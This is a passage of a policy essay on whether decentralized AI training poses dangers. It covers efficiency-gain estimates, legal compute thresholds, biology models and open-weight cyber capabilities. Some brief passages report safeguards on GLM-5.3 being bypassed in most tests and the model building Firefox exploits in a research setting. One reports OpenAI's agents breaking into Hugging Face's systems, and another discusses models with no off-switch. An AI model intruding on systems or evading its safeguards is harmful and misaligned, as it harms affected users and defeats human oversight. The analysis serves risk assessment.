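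More data won't settle the arguments about what decentralized training is for. Long wants a publicly owned competitor to the large AI companies, and thinks guaranteed access to a model, even a narrow one, would be valuable well before a network reaches the frontier. Brukhman expects communities to train specialized models for fields such as biology and materials science, and says these models don't need a frontier laboratory's resources. Clark can imagine distributed training producing many models that run on phones and laptops, while proprietary models trained with huge amounts of compute run in the cloud. A run of 1e24 or 1e25 FLOP might be enough for any of these purposes.

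In the same essay, Brukhman argues both for these modest goals and for the claim that decentralized networks will outgrow every company and country. The modest goals are easier to defend, and evidence that a community can train a good biology model supports only them. Epoch AI expects decentralized runs to remain behind the frontier, but not very far behind, and thinks they could still produce larger open models than would otherwise exist. Clark believes the political implications grow as the gap narrows, even if it never closes.

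## Whether a decentralized model must reach the frontier to be dangerous

A decentralized model could be dangerous without matching the leading laboratories' models. It would only have to be capable enough for people to do serious harm with it, and the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls every year. A capability that takes 1e26 FLOP today could be within reach of decentralized projects in two to five years. But anyone can already download open-weight models far stronger than today's decentralized ones. As long as companies keep releasing them, decentralized training adds little to the danger.

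### Two different targets

A project that wants to match the leaders has to keep up with growth in frontier training compute, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still puts at a factor of five a year. But a model does not have to keep up to remain dangerous. If it can break into a popular browser, it can do the same harm four years later unless defences have improved, however far ahead the best models are by then.

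Some reassurances about decentralized training apply only to models at the frontier, which keeps advancing. Transformer, for example, expects future frontier models to need about ten times as much compute, which would make their training easier to track. But over the same years, the compute needed to match a 2026 model will fall.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Suppose developers needed 3e25 FLOP last year to reach a certain test score and need 1e25 this year. Training has become three times as efficient, a kind of gain that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls software progress. Better algorithms are one source of it, and better data may be a larger one, because developers now filter web text carefully and generate much of their training material with other models.

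Latecomers can also use distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. Because the stronger model must already exist, distillation doesn't help the first group to reach a capability, but the second group can often reach it with much less compute.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that roughly agree: Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 3 times a year, and a guess of about 4 times a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI has since published higher figures, including a gain of about 6 times a year, which it got by combining about 40 benchmarks into one capability scale.

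| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Experiments with old and new algorithms, extrapolated to 1e23 FLOP | 2.2 times |
| Epoch AI, halving every eight months | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times |
| Amodei | 4 times |
| Epoch AI, combined benchmarks | 6 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all stages of training | 10 times (80% range: 2 to 50) |

It is hard to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, mainly because there is little data. Laboratories rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. One common method picks a capability level and tracks the smallest training run that has reached it. Because each level has only a handful of models, this method has produced results as absurd as a 30,000-fold fall in a year.

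One statistical model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Developers who tune their models to do well on benchmarks also make progress look faster than it is. But most estimates leave out much of the progress in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training.

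A tenfold gain each year would also mean a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models' designs are fairly similar. A simpler check implies a gain of only 2 to 5 times a year, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU.

Whether small runs get the full benefit is also disputed. The experiments behind the table's first row compared the transformer, the design that modern language models use, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 1e15 FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 1e25. If new methods behave like this, a decentralized run will gain less from them than a laboratory's run 200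 times its size. But the experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP, so the figure for 1e23 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

Three times a year is a cautious planning figure. The true rate is probably higher for a latecomer that can distil from a strong open-weight model.

### A worked example

Take a capability that costs 1e26 FLOP today, and round the decentralized record up to 5e23. The gap is a factor of 200. Because the target is now falling, its yearly fall multiplies the growth in decentralized compute:

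**years = log(gap) ÷ log(efficiency gain × decentralized growth)**

If efficiency improved threefold a year and decentralized compute did not grow, the 200-fold gap would close in log(200) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.8 years. After five years, the capability would require about 4e23 FLOP, slightly less than the current decentralized record. If decentralized compute also grew fivefold a year, the gap would close in log(200) ÷ log(15) ≈ 2.0 years, when the compute required and the largest decentralized run would both be a little above 1e25 FLOP.

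| Yearly efficiency gain | No growth in decentralized compute | 2.8 times a year | 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 6.7 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | 4.8 years | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 6 times | 3.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 10 times | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |

The middle column uses the average growth since INTELLECT-1. Even slow growth shortens the wait a great deal and makes the disputed efficiency rate matter much less. The losses from decentralized training also have little effect on the wait. If Covenant-72B's learning efficiency was only 50%, the gap doubles to 400, which adds about eight months if decentralized compute doesn't grow.

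The starting figure of 1e26 is harder to defend, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability takes, as Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN. Nesov estimates that a developer with the best current methods could train a model about as good as Fable 5 with that much compute.

### Whether the gains become public

The example assumes that decentralized projects can use each year's improvements. Without those improvements, a project whose compute didn't grow would never reach the target, and one whose compute grew fivefold a year would need 3.3 years instead of 2.0. If the improvements became public two years late, the first project would need 6.8 years and the second 2.8.

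The laboratories are clearly trying to keep their methods secret. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If much of the progress comes from data, secrecy may work quite well, since outsiders can't reconstruct a training set from a paper's description.

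Secrecy has limits, though, because other models can learn from a published model however its developer trained it, and developers of open-weight models often publish their methods. Public policy could also make the assumption true. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal under which developers would share their algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. This reasoning gets weaker as smaller clusters become able to use the algorithms.

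### What the legal thresholds measure

Training Covenant-72B used about 5% of the 1e25 FLOP at which the EU's extra duties begin, and about 0.5% of the 1e26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. No known decentralized run is near either threshold.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can change this threshold, and it can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

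The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models', and treats compute as one approximate indicator of them at the time the Act entered into force. The compute total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Under the recital, the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

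That leaves the direction of the adjustment open. The threshold would have to rise to keep up with the most advanced models, but fall to keep covering the capabilities that 1e25 FLOP could produce in August 2024, when the Act entered into force. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer today could match a model trained with 1e25 FLOP back then by using about 8e23 FLOP, less than twice Covenant-72B's compute. This estimate assumes average progress, though, and Covenant-72B itself scores like a model from 2023.

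AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) records that California's law took its final form on September 29, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before, describes the law as aimed at the most powerful and expensive models. The full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller developers that train a model with more than 1e26 FLOP must publish a simpler transparency report.

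However, the risks named in the law are fixed. They include expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, where one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model doesn't have to be the best in the world to do any of these things. 机器之心 reports, citing a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027.

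### The case for concern

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe three ways in which decentralized training could weaken control over AI.

Decentralized training could spread powerful capabilities to more people, adding to the effects of distillation, better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Epoch AI concludes that if governments enforce rules through large datacenters, they can't regulate models small enough for decentralized networks to train. Those models currently use around 5e23 FLOP, well below both legal thresholds. In the worked example, models of that size would be as capable in 2031 as 1e26 FLOP models are today.

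A decentralized model might be impossible to withdraw. This is already true of every open-weight release, but Kryś and colleagues point out that running such a model for many users still takes specialized chips, mostly in large clusters where a government can intervene. A network without central control could train a model, and perhaps run it, with no obvious place to stop it. Kryś and colleagues say that people in the field, including Long of Pluralis, recognize this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

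A decentralized model might also have no responsible developer. SB 53 puts its duties on a person who trained a frontier model or started its training. If a network coordinated itself and its founders had left, a regulator would have trouble finding such a person.

The second and third concerns are still mostly about the future. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training system was fully decentralized in 2025, and Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B still relied on central services. The first concern is more immediate because it doesn't require full decentralization.

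### Biology models

Specialized biology models may be an exception to the comparison with large language models, because they take much less compute to train. In 2023 a US executive order set a reporting threshold of 1e26 FLOP for general models and 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Covenant-72B used nearly five times the lower threshold, but that threshold would not have applied to it because it is a language model.

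Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula gives

6 × 40e9 × 9.3e12 ≈ 2.2e24 FLOP,

less than five times Covenant-72B's compute. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 1e24. At threefold efficiency gains, a decentralized project could match Evo 2 in about a year and a half without any more compute than Covenant-72B had.

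That doesn't make decentralized training the most likely source of a dangerous biology model. Evo 2's weights are already public, and 2.2e24 FLOP on H100s in one rented cluster would cost about $4.5 million. Such a model also needs the right training data, and Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants to limit what the model could do with those viruses. Anyone who designs a sequence still has to make and test it in a laboratory.

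### What people can already download

For general models, the strongest argument against worrying about decentralized training is that better models are freely available. Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed Fable 5 on a test of building attacks from such flaws. Decentralized projects might reach the capability in the worked example between 2028 and 2031, but at least part of it was already available to download in 2026.

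In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, published in October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox browser in an offline test environment. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. It compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 of computing each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. In each case, visiting a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

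The result has limits. Preparing and running the Firefox experiments cost more than $100,000, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Even with these limits, no decentralized model has come close to a comparable result.

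Safeguards do not prevent this kind of use either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals.

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months. Covenant-72B, by comparison, was more than two years behind on general tests.

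### How much time defenders get

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders this time. Fasano and colleagues write that the defenders given access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that models with similar capabilities were available to everyone within five months.

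Defenders would have years instead of months to prepare for decentralized models. If a capability first appeared in a closed model in 2026 and in a decentralized one in 2029, software companies would have had three years to find and fix the flaws that such a model could exploit. The companies would also have much stronger models by then.

This helps only if the fixes reach users. The Firefox experiment shows that fixes can also help attackers, because each published fix points to a flaw that many users still have. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but the fastest attack took half a day. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

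Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. One critic quoted in the article calls this claim overstated.

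The head start helps less against biological threats, because a vaccine takes months at best to develop and longer to distribute, while a software company can repair a flaw in days and send the fix to every user.

### If the open releases stopped

Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to matter more if the companies that now publish their weights stop doing so. That could happen. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it initially gave access only to selected security partners, and a serious attack using an open-weight model could persuade developers or governments to restrict access further.

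Stopping would not remove the models people had already downloaded. For the first few years, the last open-weight release would probably remain stronger than anything a decentralized project could pretrain. A project could get further by starting from that release and adding reinforcement learning. In the worked example, decentralized pretraining would take roughly two to five years to start producing capabilities beyond those of the models people could already download, and longer if the last release was stronger than the model in the example.

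By then, small companies could rent a single cluster instead. If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that costs $205 million to train on rented H100s today would cost about $8 million in three years, even if rents stayed the same. Many companies could pay that and publish the resulting model. Unlike a decentralized run, a rented cluster has a known customer and an owner who can refuse the job, so a government could still hold someone responsible.

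Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it enables beyond what people could already do without it. They add that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defences are good enough. By that standard, if Z.ai and its competitors stopped publishing weights, the risk from decentralized training would change more than it would from a run ten times the size of Covenant-72B.
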